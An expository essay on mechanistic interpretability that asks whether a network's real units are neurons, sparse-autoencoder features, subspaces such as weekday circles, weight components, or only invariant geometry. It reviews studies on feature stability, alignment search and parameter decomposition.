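Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order, changing only the random starting weights. They matched the latents one to one and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder and the decoder directions had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. This threshold allows an angle of up to about 45 degrees, which is still much closer than unrelated directions, since those are nearly perpendicular in a space this large.

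Only 30% of latents were shared between training runs for an SAE with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for one with about 33,000 latents on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of a run's latents appeared in none of the other eight. Many of these had clear descriptions, so any single run probably misses features that a person would recognize. Overlap between runs was lower for larger dictionaries. It was higher for the older SAE design with a sparsity penalty than for TopK, which is in some tension with Song and colleagues' case for TopK.

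SAEs can learn similar directions partly because they started from the same weights. Paulo and Belrose learned that every SAE in Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope collection began from the same random seed, and they think this probably helped another group match latents across layers. Korznikov and colleagues observed that an SAE's loss levels off while its decoder directions are still close to where they started.

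*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) gives the fullest answer so far. They trained 96 TopK SAEs, each with 16,384 latents, on one layer of GPT-2 and measured how often each latent's decoder direction had a close match in the other runs. On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of runs. Roughly 52% of latents reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and about 10% in at most 5%. These results show much more agreement between runs than Paulo and Belrose found, but they come from a smaller dictionary and a different model, and the encoder directions did not have to match.

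Gerasimov and colleagues also found that deleting stable latents hurt both the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than deleting four times as many unstable ones. They deleted more of the unstable latents because those fire less often. Descriptions of unstable latents tended to mention word fragments or punctuation, while descriptions of stable ones more often concerned phrases, grammar or meaning.

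Gerasimov and colleagues suspect that many unstable latents come from regions where several sets of directions fit about equally well. In a synthetic test, they placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. Different runs recovered the 80 almost perfectly and agreed on roughly where the plane was, but a latent for one of the 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. In GPT-2, unstable latents from different runs also occupied much the same region. But that region had an effective dimension of around 60% of the whole space, so a good deal of overlap would arise by chance. The researchers do not claim that this mechanism accounts for every unstable latent.

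*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) proves that two SAEs can have the same dictionary and reconstruct equally well but use different latents on the same activations. It also proves that both the dictionary and the codes are nearly unique if the reconstruction error is low, the directions that occur together are close to perpendicular, and features appear in sufficiently varied combinations.

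On Pythia 160M, matched directions from two standard TopK SAEs had an average cosine similarity of 0.81, close to the 0.80 that Song and colleagues report for language-model activations. But the SAEs' overlap score was 0.40, which means they shared only about 23 of the 40 latents active on each input. Allowing latents to take negative values, so that one latent can represent two opposite directions, raised this to about 31. Nelson and colleagues also tried penalizing overlapping directions and using a more powerful encoder. With all three changes, two runs on synthetic data matched almost completely, but two runs on Pythia matched slightly less well than two standard SAEs did.

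Other methods gain stability by being choosier about what goes on the list:

- Gerasimov and colleagues pooled latents from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear and briefly trained a new SAE from them. It explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary one.
- Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, added a penalty on large weights. Among latents that remained in use, the share common to different runs rose from under 2% to about 35%.

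In Jedryszek and Crook's experiment, though, the number of latents in use fell from 16,384 to 1,699 at the sparsity level where they give both counts. The number of shared latents therefore rose from at most about 330 to roughly 600. This is an improvement, but much of the jump in the percentage of shared latents comes from the shorter list. Jedryszek and Crook suspect that training a smaller SAE would have given many of the same features.

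### Scores without learning

High interpretability scores cannot show which list is right, because SAEs often score about as well on untrained models. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares SAEs for Pythia models of up to 6.9 billion parameters with SAEs for copies with random weights. A language model described each latent, then used the description to judge which marked words had activated it. The gap in scores between trained and random models was smaller for larger models, and scores fell to near chance only when each word got a new random vector every time it appeared.

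A likely reason is that text is already sparse. A rare word keeps a distinctive vector as it passes through a random network, so an SAE can find that vector and a language model can describe it. In the trained models, latents in later layers responded to a wider range of words, as we would expect of more abstract features, while in the random models they still responded to only one or a few words. So training does change the latents, but the usual score doesn't reflect the change.

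Korznikov and colleagues randomized the SAE instead of the language model. In one version, they kept the cosine similarity between each decoder direction and its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. These restricted SAEs scored close to fully trained ones on interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), detecting specified concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The restriction is fairly loose, because a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned feature. Even so, the results show that dictionaries with quite different directions can score almost the same.

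Reproducibility is a better test. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on an untrained GPT-2, almost no latents were stable, although many still had convincing descriptions. The stable half of the trained model's dictionary is therefore probably not an artifact of the method.

### One direction, four tasks

Everything so far assumes that each direction has one meaning. Hewitt tested this with steering, which means adding a vector to a model's activations to change its behavior. Hewitt used gradient descent to find a single vector that steers a language model toward four different tasks, such as writing with negative sentiment, each at a different strength. This conflicts with the idea that scaling a vector changes only the intensity of its effect. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer toward a different task, but whose sum steers toward an unrelated third task. This conflicts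 with the idea that adding vectors combines their meanings.

A few ReLU neurons are enough to see how this can happen. If $s$ is the strength of a vector, then

$$\text{ReLU}(s-1) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(s-2) + \text{ReLU}(s-3)$$

equals 1 at $s = 2$ and 0 at $s = 4$. Add 2 to each of the three thresholds, and the same formula gives 0 at $s = 2$ and 1 at $s = 4$. Later layers can therefore respond to one direction in separate bands. Sums work in a similar way. With strengths $s_1$ and $s_2$ for two vectors, $\text{ReLU}(s_1 - s_2)$ is on when only the first is present, and $\text{ReLU}(s_1 + s_2 - 1)$ is on only when both are.

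One objection is that Hewitt's vectors are artificial, because an optimizer searched for vectors with these effects and ordinary text may never push the model along those directions, or never that far. Hewitt responds that nobody has precisely defined what makes a direction natural. Directions found by SAEs or by averaging activations have no obvious claim to being natural, and vectors trained by gradient descent steer better. *Behavior Is Not Representation* adds to the doubt. Shukla broke steering vectors for 950 concepts in Gemma 2 2B down into SAE latents, and the latent for the intended concept was among the top 20 at most 0.4% of the time. That mismatch could come from the steering vectors, the SAE or both.

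Hewitt's experiments show that linearity has to be checked for each direction. The claim "this direction means negative sentiment" is incomplete unless it specifies how strong the direction is and what else is present. As Hewitt accepts, the experiments do not rule out directions that behave linearly over the range of strengths that ordinary text produces. One could defend the hypothesis by measuring how strongly a direction is active on ordinary text and showing that it has the same kind of effect throughout that range.

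### Useful without being unique

Nelson and colleagues call uniqueness a "bare minimum" for some uses of SAEs, arguing that two different accounts of a model's mechanism cannot both be correct. But they can both be correct if they don't conflict. For example, "blue at 3 and square at 4" and "blue square at 5" describe the same vector, and neither leads to a false prediction about it. By contrast, anyone who trusts the label of the "starts with S" latent will wrongly expect it to fire on "short".

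Leask and colleagues think that SAEs may still be useful and that researchers should choose a size to suit the task. Paulo and Belrose likewise regard an SAE's latents as a useful way to divide activation space. Someone who wants a detector for one concept can check a latent against labeled examples, even if another run would have divided the remaining concepts differently. Latents did about as well as neurons for tracing how a model picks a verb.

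Bricken and colleagues left open whether models are really made of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact. They did take the appearance of similar features in different models as a sign that features are more than an accident of one network. Later evidence supports a mixed answer. About half the latents in the GPT-2 study reappeared in nearly every run, and training the language model made them stable. But the SAE determines how finely concepts are divided and where the lines fall in crowded regions. Leask and colleagues, for example, chose dictionary sizes from 768 to 98,304 latents for a single layer of GPT-2.

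## Could the units be subspaces, curved surfaces or parts of the weights?

In Gerasimov and colleagues' synthetic test, SAEs found the same plane but different directions within it, so a network's real units might include planes as well as single directions.

### Weekdays on a circle

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found planes of this kind in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They grouped SAE latents with similar decoder directions and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. In one reconstruction, the days of the week lay in order around a circle.

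Suppose the circle has radius 1 and Monday is at (1, 0). The days are 51.4 degrees apart, so Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Both have the same first coordinate, so that coordinate alone isn't enough to identify the day or the one after it. Moving forward one day changes the first coordinate to −0.22 for Tuesday and to 1 for Sunday. With both coordinates, turning by 51.4 degrees takes any day to the next.

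The plane is a property of the network, but we chose the axes within it. We could have put Thursday at (1, 0) without changing the rule. If the days are equally common, the points vary equally in every direction within the plane, so we couldn't pick out an axis by looking for the direction of greatest variation.

Any two features span a plane, so Engels and colleagues needed a way to tell a true two-dimensional feature from a pair of one-dimensional ones. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift of the axes reveals one of two patterns:

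- The two coordinates are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be.
- The feature is a mixture of parts that are never active together, as when a model has a separate direction for each breed of dog.

Real activations rarely fit either pattern exactly, so they measure how close a feature $f$ comes to each:

$$S = \min_{\text{rotations}} I(a;b), \qquad M_\epsilon = \max_{v,\,c}\; P\Big(|v\cdot f + c| < \epsilon\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[(v\cdot f + c)^2]}\Big)$$

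Here $I(a;b)$ is the mutual information between the two coordinates, or how much knowing one tells us about the other. $M_\epsilon$ is the largest share of points that fit in a narrow band around a straight line, with $\epsilon$ set to 0.1. A true two-dimensional feature should have a high $S$ and a low $M_\epsilon$. We can work out both for some idealized cases:

| Points in the plane | $S$ | $M_\epsilon$ |
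|---|---|---|
| Two independent features, spread evenly over a square | 0 bits | about 11% |
| Two equally common features, never active together | 1 bit | just over 50% |
| Seven equally common days on a circle | 1.95 bits | 29% |

The $S$ of the independent features is too low, and the $M_\epsilon$ of the features that never occur together is too high. The circle scores reasonably well on both. In GPT-2, the groups for weekdays, months and years all ranked in the top 28 of 1,000 on a score combining the two measures. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the test gives only a degree of reducibility, so someone still has to choose a cutoff.

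The test also uses only activations, so they checked separately whether models use the circles. They gave Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and moved the activation to another day's position on the circle. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the layer's entire activation.

### What lies between the days?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very late on Monday" lay slightly toward Tuesday, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) tested this idea and found that the circle behaves more like seven separate states. In Llama 3.1 8B, adding a clock time moved a day's position on the circle by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighboring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. Pushing the activation halfway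 to the next day changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, but equally large pushes along a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours.

Gupta and colleagues also moved an early layer's activation around the circle at a steady speed. The model's output barely changed near each day and changed quickly in between. This shows that drawing a smooth curve through a few points does not make every position on the curve meaningful. There are only seven weekdays, though, and a more continuous concept such as color might behave differently.

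A model can also represent a concept on a circle without using the circle to calculate. In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) studied how Llama 3.1 8B answers questions such as "what month is six months after August?" The model represents months on a circle, but it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and converts 14 to February, rather than moving August six steps around the circle. When the researchers copied the model's representation of the sum from a months question into an ordinary addition problem, the model tended to output 14, and the copying never made a month more likely.

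The addition depends on 28 neurons, about 0.2% of those in one layer. Groups of them write to different planes, where numbers lie on circles with periods such as 2, 5 and 10. On the circle with period 10, 4 and 14 share a position, so a number's position gives its last digit. Neurons and planes are both useful units here, because the neurons do the arithmetic and the planes hold the results. This is compatible with the earlier interventions, which changed the month or weekday that goes into the calculation.

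### A curve for counting characters

Some representations curve through more than two dimensions. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. The model receives tokens rather than an image of the page, so it has to count the characters already on the line. The paper found that the model represents this count as a position on a curve in a low-dimensional subspace. The model adds up token lengths to find the position, and attention heads then "twist" the curve to help determine where the line should end.

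A ReLU neuron can single out character counts near 40 if the counts lie along an arc, but not if they lie along a straight line. On a line, a neuron that switched on at 40 characters would stay on for every higher count, or for every lower one. On an arc, a neuron whose weights point in the direction of 40 receives the cosine of the angle between 40 and the current count. With a threshold of 0.94, it responds only to counts within 20 degrees of 40.

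Sparse features divide Haiku's curve in much this way, with each one covering its own stretch. Gurnee and colleagues compare these features to place cells, which fire when an animal is in a particular location. A list of SAE latents would therefore contain several units where someone studying the geometry would count a single curve. If we treat the curve as one unit, we still have to decide how many dimensions to include and how to fill the gaps between measured points.

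### Finding a subspace by swapping it

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) introduced distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds a subspace through its effect on the output. The researcher first proposes an algorithm that the network might be using, such as "take the starting month, then add the offset". To find where the network stores one of the algorithm's variables, DAS proceeds as follows:

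1. Choose a layer, a token position and a number of dimensions $k$.
2. Run the network on an original prompt and on a second prompt where the variable has a different value. Call the two activation vectors $h_o$ and $h_c$.
3. Replace the part of $h_o$ that lies in a $k$-dimensional subspace with the same part of $h_c$:

$$h = h_o + R\,(R^\top h_c - R^\top h_o)$$

4. Let the network finish its computation. Adjust $R$, whose $k$ columns are perpendicular and have length 1, until the output matches what the algorithm would give after the same swap.

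For example, let $k = 1$ and let $R$ be the direction (0.6, 0.8). If $h_o$ is (3, 4) and $h_c$ is (10, 0), their components along this direction are 5 and 6. The swap changes $h_o$'s component from 5 to 6, which gives (3.6, 4.8), and leaves the perpendicular component unchanged.

The score is the share of new prompt pairs on which the network gives the answer the algorithm predicts. For the starting month, Feucht and colleagues found a score close to 100% just before the layer where the addition happens. The score was about 80 points lower just after that layer, which suggests that the layer had already used the month to compute the sum.

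DAS does not identify axes inside the subspace. If we rotate the columns of $R$ with a rotation matrix $Q$, the swap stays the same because $RQ(RQ)^\top = RR^\top$. The researcher also has to choose the number of dimensions, although in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) the method learns this number during training instead. Feucht and colleagues tried up to eight dimensions for weekdays and months, and the largest number usually worked best, even though a circle needs only two.

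Even a perfect score doesn't show that a subspace is the smallest meaningful unit. In the original DAS experiments, a subspace for lexical entailment (whether one word's meaning implies another's) scored perfectly but could be divided into parts that represented the individual words. A subspace that represented whether two things were equal could not be divided this way.

### When the search can fit anything

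DAS uses a rotation to line up the network's activations with an algorithm's variables. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) allowed any invertible map instead. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any network can then be lined up with any algorithm for the task. One assumption is that no two inputs give the same activations. This lets the map work like a lookup table, which identifies each input from its activations and makes every swap produce the right output.

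Maps like this can also be learned in practice. In one test, a model reads about Juana and Kristi finding a mango and has to complete "Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". A flexible map reached 100% accuracy on swaps in language models with random weights. Those models can't do the task, so the algorithm must have come from the map.

One reply is to restrict the maps, usually to rotations or other linear maps. In a 410-million-parameter model, the scores of linear maps rose roughly in step with the model's ability during training, while the most flexible map scored almost perfectly from the start. But using only linear maps assumes that the network stores the variable linearly, so a high score isn't independent evidence that it does. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how flexible a map should be.

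Another reply is to test the map on different data. The flexible map failed when the test prompts used different names from the training prompts. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) likewise argue that the question of which maps to allow is best considered in terms of generalization and prediction. They warn that if the restrictions are too loose, we will credit a system with too many representations.

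Restricting the maps to rotations still leaves a loophole, as Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Parasite Features*, show with a thought experiment. Suppose a model picks "is" or "are" by looking along a direction for grammatical number, where −1 means singular and 1 means plural. Add a neuron that records whether the subject is male or female, but has no outgoing weights and so can't affect anything. Here is a version with numbers, in which the new neuron is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman":

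| | Gender neuron | Number direction |
|---|---|---|
| Original prompt, "The man next to the counter" | −2 | −1 |
| Second prompt, "The woman next to the counter" | 2 | −1 |
| Original prompt after swapping along the 45-degree direction | 0 | 1 |

After the swap, the model uses "are" to continue the sentence about the man. DAS would so support the false claim that the model uses a subject's gender to choose between singular and plural verbs. The 45-degree direction reads gender from one place and writes grammatical number to another, a link that doesn't exist in the model.

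The same team found such spurious features in trained language models, on verb agreement and two-digit addition tasks, using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations. In the gender example, we could detect the problem by changing each direction separately, because changing the gender neuron alone does nothing. This test is harder to use in a real model, where almost every direction has some effect.

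### Pieces of the weights

Subspaces describe a network's state at one point in its computation. Researchers also look for units in the weights, which do the computing. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), or SPD, splits a network's weights into components that should add up to the original weights. Each component should be as simple as possible, and as few as possible should be needed on any one input. At the interpretability company Goodfire, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues developed SPD into a method called VPD in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026).

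VPD writes each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

$$W \approx \sum_c U_c V_c^\top$$

Each piece reads the activations along one direction, $V_c$, and writes along another, $U_c$. A small leftover term makes the sum exact. The directions that lie in the residual stream rotate with it, as a neuron's weight vectors do.

The sum alone doesn't determine the pieces. For example, a matrix that passes two coordinates through unchanged could be split into one piece that passes the component along (1, 0) and another that passes the component along (0, 1), but the directions (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) would work just as well. If every input lies along one of the last two directions, the second pair of pieces needs only one piece for each input, while the first needs both, so VPD would favor the second pair.

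VPD trains a separate network to give each piece an importance between 0 and 1 for each input. A piece with importance 0 should be removable, wholly or partly, without changing the output, whatever happens to the other unneeded pieces. If two pieces cancel each other's effect on the output, removing both does no harm but removing only one does, so both count as needed. SPD tests whether pieces are removable by weakening random selections of them. VPD also searches for the most damaging selection, and it penalizes pieces that many inputs need.

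Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They allowed 38,912 pieces, of which 9,972 remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each token position. The pieces in use cover the attention layers as well as the MLPs, yet there are fewer of them than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. Because VPD treats an MLP layer's two matrices separately, a decomposition into individual neurons would need two pieces per neuron, or 24,576 in total.

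The number of live pieces varied a lot between layers. The first layer had 3,709 and the second only 848, though each has 3,072 neurons. In the attention layers, some pieces spanned several heads. A single computation can be spread over more than one head, even if an individual head passes the invariance test for a natural unit.

These counts describe the model only approximately. Keeping just the pieces with an importance above zero raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model reached after about 12% of its training compute. A long search for damaging removals also found much more harmful ones than a short search did. With 160 search steps, the outputs diverged from the original model's by about 25, compared with 67 when all the weight matrices were set to zero.

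Bushnaq and colleagues also had to choose how to balance the five terms in VPD's loss, how hard to search for damaging removals, and when to group pieces into larger components, and they say they are not confident that their choices are the best ones. They noticed that some pieces seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of the input. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* points out that VPD would struggle to separate circuits that a model uses on every token, because dividing them does not reduce the number of pieces each input needs.

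The individual weight is a still smaller candidate. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, 2026) found that 12 to 31% of the weights in a weight-sparse transformer had a single short description of what they were for. Most weights in such a transformer are zero. A random rotation of the residual stream would fill in the zeros, so the sparsity gives the coordinates a special status that they lack in an ordinary transformer. Engineers choose how sparse to make the model.

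### Splitting a single neuron

A neuron's weights might also contain several units. ROTATE, a method from Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, splits them into "vocabulary channels" without running the model on any text. It starts with one of the neuron's weight vectors, $w$, and works in three steps:

1. Multiply a candidate direction by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If a few tokens have extreme scores, the scores have a high kurtosis, which often means the direction concerns one concept.
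2. Adjust the direction to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from $w$. The result is one channel.
3. Hide the tokens with the most extreme scores and search again.

This use of kurtosis does not depend on the stream's stored coordinates. Despite its name, ROTATE reaches each channel by reflecting $w$. A reflection can turn a vector into any other vector of the same length, so only the penalty ties the channels to the neuron.

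Avrahamy and colleagues tested 100 neurons from each of two layers in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B. A language model described each channel, then wrote text that matched the description and neutral text for comparison. The matching text activated the neuron significantly more strongly than the neutral text for 46 to 71% of channels, depending on the layer, compared with 33 to 49% for SAE features that resembled the neuron's weights. Repeated searches from different starting points also found the same channels, which is encouraging given that SAE latents are unstable.

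Other results are less surprising than they look. Fifty channels together reproduced a neuron's weight vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95, but fifty otherwise unrelated directions would reach 0.95 if each had a similarity of only 0.4 to that vector. Removing a channel from a neuron's reading weights nearly silenced the neuron on inputs assigned to that channel and hardly affected it on others. Some of this difference follows from the method, which assigned each input to the channel it matched most closely.

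The network does not process the channels separately either, because the nonlinearity acts on the sum of their contributions. If one channel contributes 2 to a ReLU neuron's input and another contributes −2, the neuron outputs 0, whereas two separate neurons would output 2 and 0. Channels may still help explain what makes a neuron fire. But we can't tell how many units a neuron contains by counting its channels, because Avrahamy and colleagues set the search to run fifty times for each weight vector.

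## Is there a fact about which units are the real ones?

A neuron whose weights split into fifty vocabulary channels still applies its nonlinearity only once, to a single sum. Someone interested in how the network computes might count it as one unit, and someone interested in what the network represents might count several. Whether one of them must be wrong depends on what makes something a unit. Four views cover most of the debate:

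- Neurons are the real units, because the network's equations single them out.
- Features are the real units, because we should divide a network according to what it represents.
- Only what survives every symmetry is real, which leaves relations such as angles and distances but no list of parts.
- The right unit depends on the question, and several lists can be correct.

### Neurons and bytes

The nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, and for some kinds of network, the function the network computes determines its neurons up to order and scale. A finished model also has a definite number of neurons, whereas a researcher who trains an SAE has to choose how many latents it has. Cammarata concludes that researchers should study neurons and circuits directly, and says the alternative starts from a list of hypothesized features and usually ignores the original network. Tigges and colleagues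 call neurons atomic units of computation.

The units a network computes with don't have to be its units of meaning. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases*, Olah compares a network's weights to a compiled program and its architecture to the virtual machine that runs it. An ordinary computer divides memory into bytes of eight bits each. A programmer can pack eight yes-or-no settings into one byte or spread one large number over eight bytes. The bytes are real, and we need them to predict exactly what the machine will do, but we can't count them to find out how many variables a program has.

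Neurons can be shared in the same way. Tigges and colleagues describe a neuron for Colorado that also has a rare "Tornado" mode, though the two words share an ending, so even these uses may be related. For a neuron to count as polysemantic, *Understanding AI from the Inside* also requires that changing its activation affects the model's behavior for both concepts. A neuron that computes ReLU(Colorado + tornado) could meet this condition, and it would still be a single neuron no matter how we reordered or rescaled the layer.

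The equations therefore determine which neurons a network has, but not how many things each one represents. They do so only for the MLP layers, so a complete list of a transformer's parts must also cover attention and the residual stream.

### Features and the problem of content

Two networks can recognize Texas with different neurons or different numbers of neurons. If we divide networks into units by what they represent, both have a Texas feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* treats features as a more general unit than neurons because concepts may not line up with individual neurons. It applies the same causal test to features as to neurons: strengthening or suppressing a feature should change the behavior associated with its concept.

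This view needs a rule for deciding when two things have the same content. Researchers don't even agree on what kind of object a feature is. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four uses of "feature": individual neurons, directions in activation space, entries in an SAE's dictionary, and components of a circuit. It attributes the ambiguity to disagreement about the right level of analysis.

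The choice of rule matters even for a single neuron. The Llama 3.1 neuron that adds "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel writer has two contents if we go by what activates it, but only one if we go by what it writes. If we require both causes and effects to match before counting something as one feature, the neuron carries two features with the same effect. Experiments can establish all the causes and effects without settling which of these rules to adopt.

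### Can we compare spaces without matching their axes?

Philosophers ran into the same problem when they tried to compare minds. Paul Churchland proposed in 1989 that a neural network captures similarity of meaning by placing similar things close together in its activation space. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that two concepts can be close together only if they are in the same space. They argued that two people's spaces are the same only if their dimensions have the same meanings, and that to establish this we would already need to know when two meanings are the same, which they saw as the old problem of semantic identity.

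The objection applies to anyone who compares coordinates directly. If two networks both represent a color as (3, 4), we can conclude nothing from the match until we know what each network's axes are.

Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that we can compare distances instead. Their method has three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs, and label each activation vector with the input that produced it.
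2. Within each network, measure the distance between every pair of vectors.
3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

Suppose the distances between red and orange, orange and blue, and red and blue are 1, 4 and 4.5 in one network and 2, 8 and 9 in another. The correlation between the two sets of distances is 1, even if the first network has three hidden units and the second has ten. Shifting, rotating or reflecting either space does not change its distances, and the correlation does not depend on their overall scale.

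Laakso and Cottrell tested the method on small networks that learned to sort 627 color samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. The networks received the samples in four encodings, which they compare to the sensory systems of different species. Three were based on measurements of the light at various wavelengths. The fourth was only the sample's number in a catalog arranged by color. For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units each.

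The correlations were above 0.87 for networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 across the three encodings based on light. They were somewhat lower between networks trained on these encodings and networks trained on catalog numbers. In another experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from one to ten. Networks with one or two units failed to learn the task, but among the rest, the average correlation between networks with the same encoding was 0.934.

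These results show that two networks can represent a set of inputs in nearly the same way even with different numbers of units and different axes. The evidence is weaker for networks trained on different encodings of the inputs. The three light-based encodings already resembled one another before learning. In the experiment with varying numbers of units, the correlation between networks trained on light and those trained on catalog numbers was only about 0.3, which Laakso and Cottrell think was most likely due to shorter training. All the networks had also learned the same five labels, so some agreement was to be expected.

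Churchland drew on Laakso and Cottrell's work in a reply, also in 1998. Their work is a good answer to Fodor and Lepore's claim that we have to identify the dimensions first, but it gives degrees of similarity rather than a rule for when two concepts are exactly the same. Laakso and Cottrell also accept that each representation's meaning depends on its relations to the others, so learning something new may slightly change what a network's old representations mean.

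The method also relies on the labels. If seven points representing the days are evenly spaced on a circle, moving every label forward by one doesn't change the distance between any two labeled days. We therefore can't tell from the distances alone which point is Monday. We know only because we recorded which input produced it.

Most importantly for the choice of units, the method can't identify a network's parts. Suppose one network has a separate neuron for each color, and another has the same activations after a rotation, so that every neuron responds to several colors. The distances between activation patterns are the same in both networks. Neuroscientists have a related problem with Representational Similarity Analysis, their standard tool for comparing brains with artificial networks. It also compares patterns of distances, and Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show how it can lead to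 wrong conclusions about the mechanisms behind them.

### Relations without parts

One response is to stop looking for parts and describe only the relations between patterns of neural activity, as some neuroscientists already do. Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, explain that the usual summary, which records the distances between these patterns, leaves out the roles of individual neurons. They propose going further, from geometry to topology, which describes how a space is connected rather than exactly how far apart its points are. They want a description that ignores noise and quirks of individual brains that don't affect computation.

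For the residual stream, this approach agrees with the rotation argument, which leaves distances unchanged and makes individual coordinates arbitrary. In a layer of ReLU neurons, however, the situation is reversed. Suppose two neurons represent three inputs as follows:

| Input | Original activations | After multiplying the first neuron's incoming weights by 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | (1, 1) | (4, 1) |
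| Dog | (2, 1) | (8, 1) |
| Car | (1, 3) | (4, 3) |

If we also divide the first neuron's outgoing weights by 4, the network computes the same function as before. But the distances between inputs change. Before the rescaling, the cat is 1 away from the dog and 2 away from the car. Afterwards, it is 4 away from the dog and still 2 away from the car. Which input is most similar to "cat" therefore depends on an arbitrary choice of scale, even though the two neurons stay the same.

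What survives therefore varies from one part of a transformer to another, and all four combinations occur:

| Changes that preserve the function | Where they apply | Individual axes survive | Relative distances survive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering | GELU neurons | Yes | Yes |
| Reordering and positive rescaling | ReLU neurons | Yes | No |
| Rotation | Residual stream with RMSNorm | No | Yes |
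| Any invertible matrix | Queries and keys without rotary encoding | No | No |

In the last row, the scores between queries and keys stay the same, as does the number of dimensions. A subspace remains a subspace, although the angles within it may change.

The principle that only invariant things are real therefore gives us a list of parts in some places in the network but not in others, so people who defend neurons and people who defend geometry can both be right about different places. The parts it gives us in an MLP layer are the neurons, while in the residual stream it gives us only angles and distances between directions, and no reason to divide the space along any particular axes.

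### Is surviving a symmetry necessary?

The result of the invariance test depends on which changes we allow. If we allowed every change that preserves a network's outputs, we could replace a network that adds numbers with a lookup table that gives the same answers. Nothing inside the network would survive the replacement, so we would have to conclude that there is no fact about whether the network adds, and people who study mechanisms would reject that conclusion.

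Even without replacing the network, we could describe its activations in nonlinear coordinates. For example, we can describe the activation vector of a two-neuron layer by its length and angle, so (3, 4) becomes a length of 5 and an angle of about 53 degrees. If we rewrite the neighboring layers to match, the outputs stay the same. The neurons have no special status in this description. If we allow every smooth, reversible change of coordinates, we also lose all distances and angles, and keep mostly the number of dimensions and topological facts, such as whether the activations form a loop.

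We can keep neurons as real units only if we limit the test to changes that produce another network of the same architecture. Rotating the residual stream qualifies, once we have absorbed the normalization scales, because the result is an ordinary transformer with different weights. This limit excludes switching to lengths and angles, because the rewritten layers no longer consist of weighted sums and elementwise nonlinearities.

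This limit is a choice, though a reasonable one when we want to know how a particular kind of network works. It excludes a trained model's stored coordinates, which Yao and colleagues treat as facts about the weights and the training run rather than the function. So if a coordinate fails the test, that is evidence only that it isn't a real part of the computation.

### Is it sufficient?

The Colorado neuron shows that something can pass the test without being a single unit of meaning. The test also doesn't settle how large the units are. A layer with 3,072 neurons contains about 4.7 million pairs of neurons, and each pair survives reordering and rescaling as well as a single neuron does, as does the whole layer.

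Single neurons are the smallest pieces that the nonlinearity handles separately, which is a good reason to call them the smallest units of the layer's computation. However, that does not always make them the most useful units. Arora and colleagues changed a model's answer about Dallas by suppressing a group of "Texas" neurons, and the group may be a better unit for explaining that answer than any single neuron in it.

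We therefore need other evidence to choose among the remaining candidates. We can test whether changing a candidate has the effect we predicted, whether we can change it without disturbing the others, and whether it reappears when we train the network again. A candidate can pass some of these tests and fail others, so someone has to decide which test matters most.

### Several correct lists

There may be no single set of real units. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) criticizes the "One True Decomposition", its name for the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts, whatever we want to explain. It recommends explanatory pluralism, the view that scientists often need several overlapping models for different purposes, and denies that lower-level mechanisms are more real than higher-level ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*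 (2026) likewise treats neurons, SAE features and the geometry of populations of neurons as descriptions at different scales that need not conflict.

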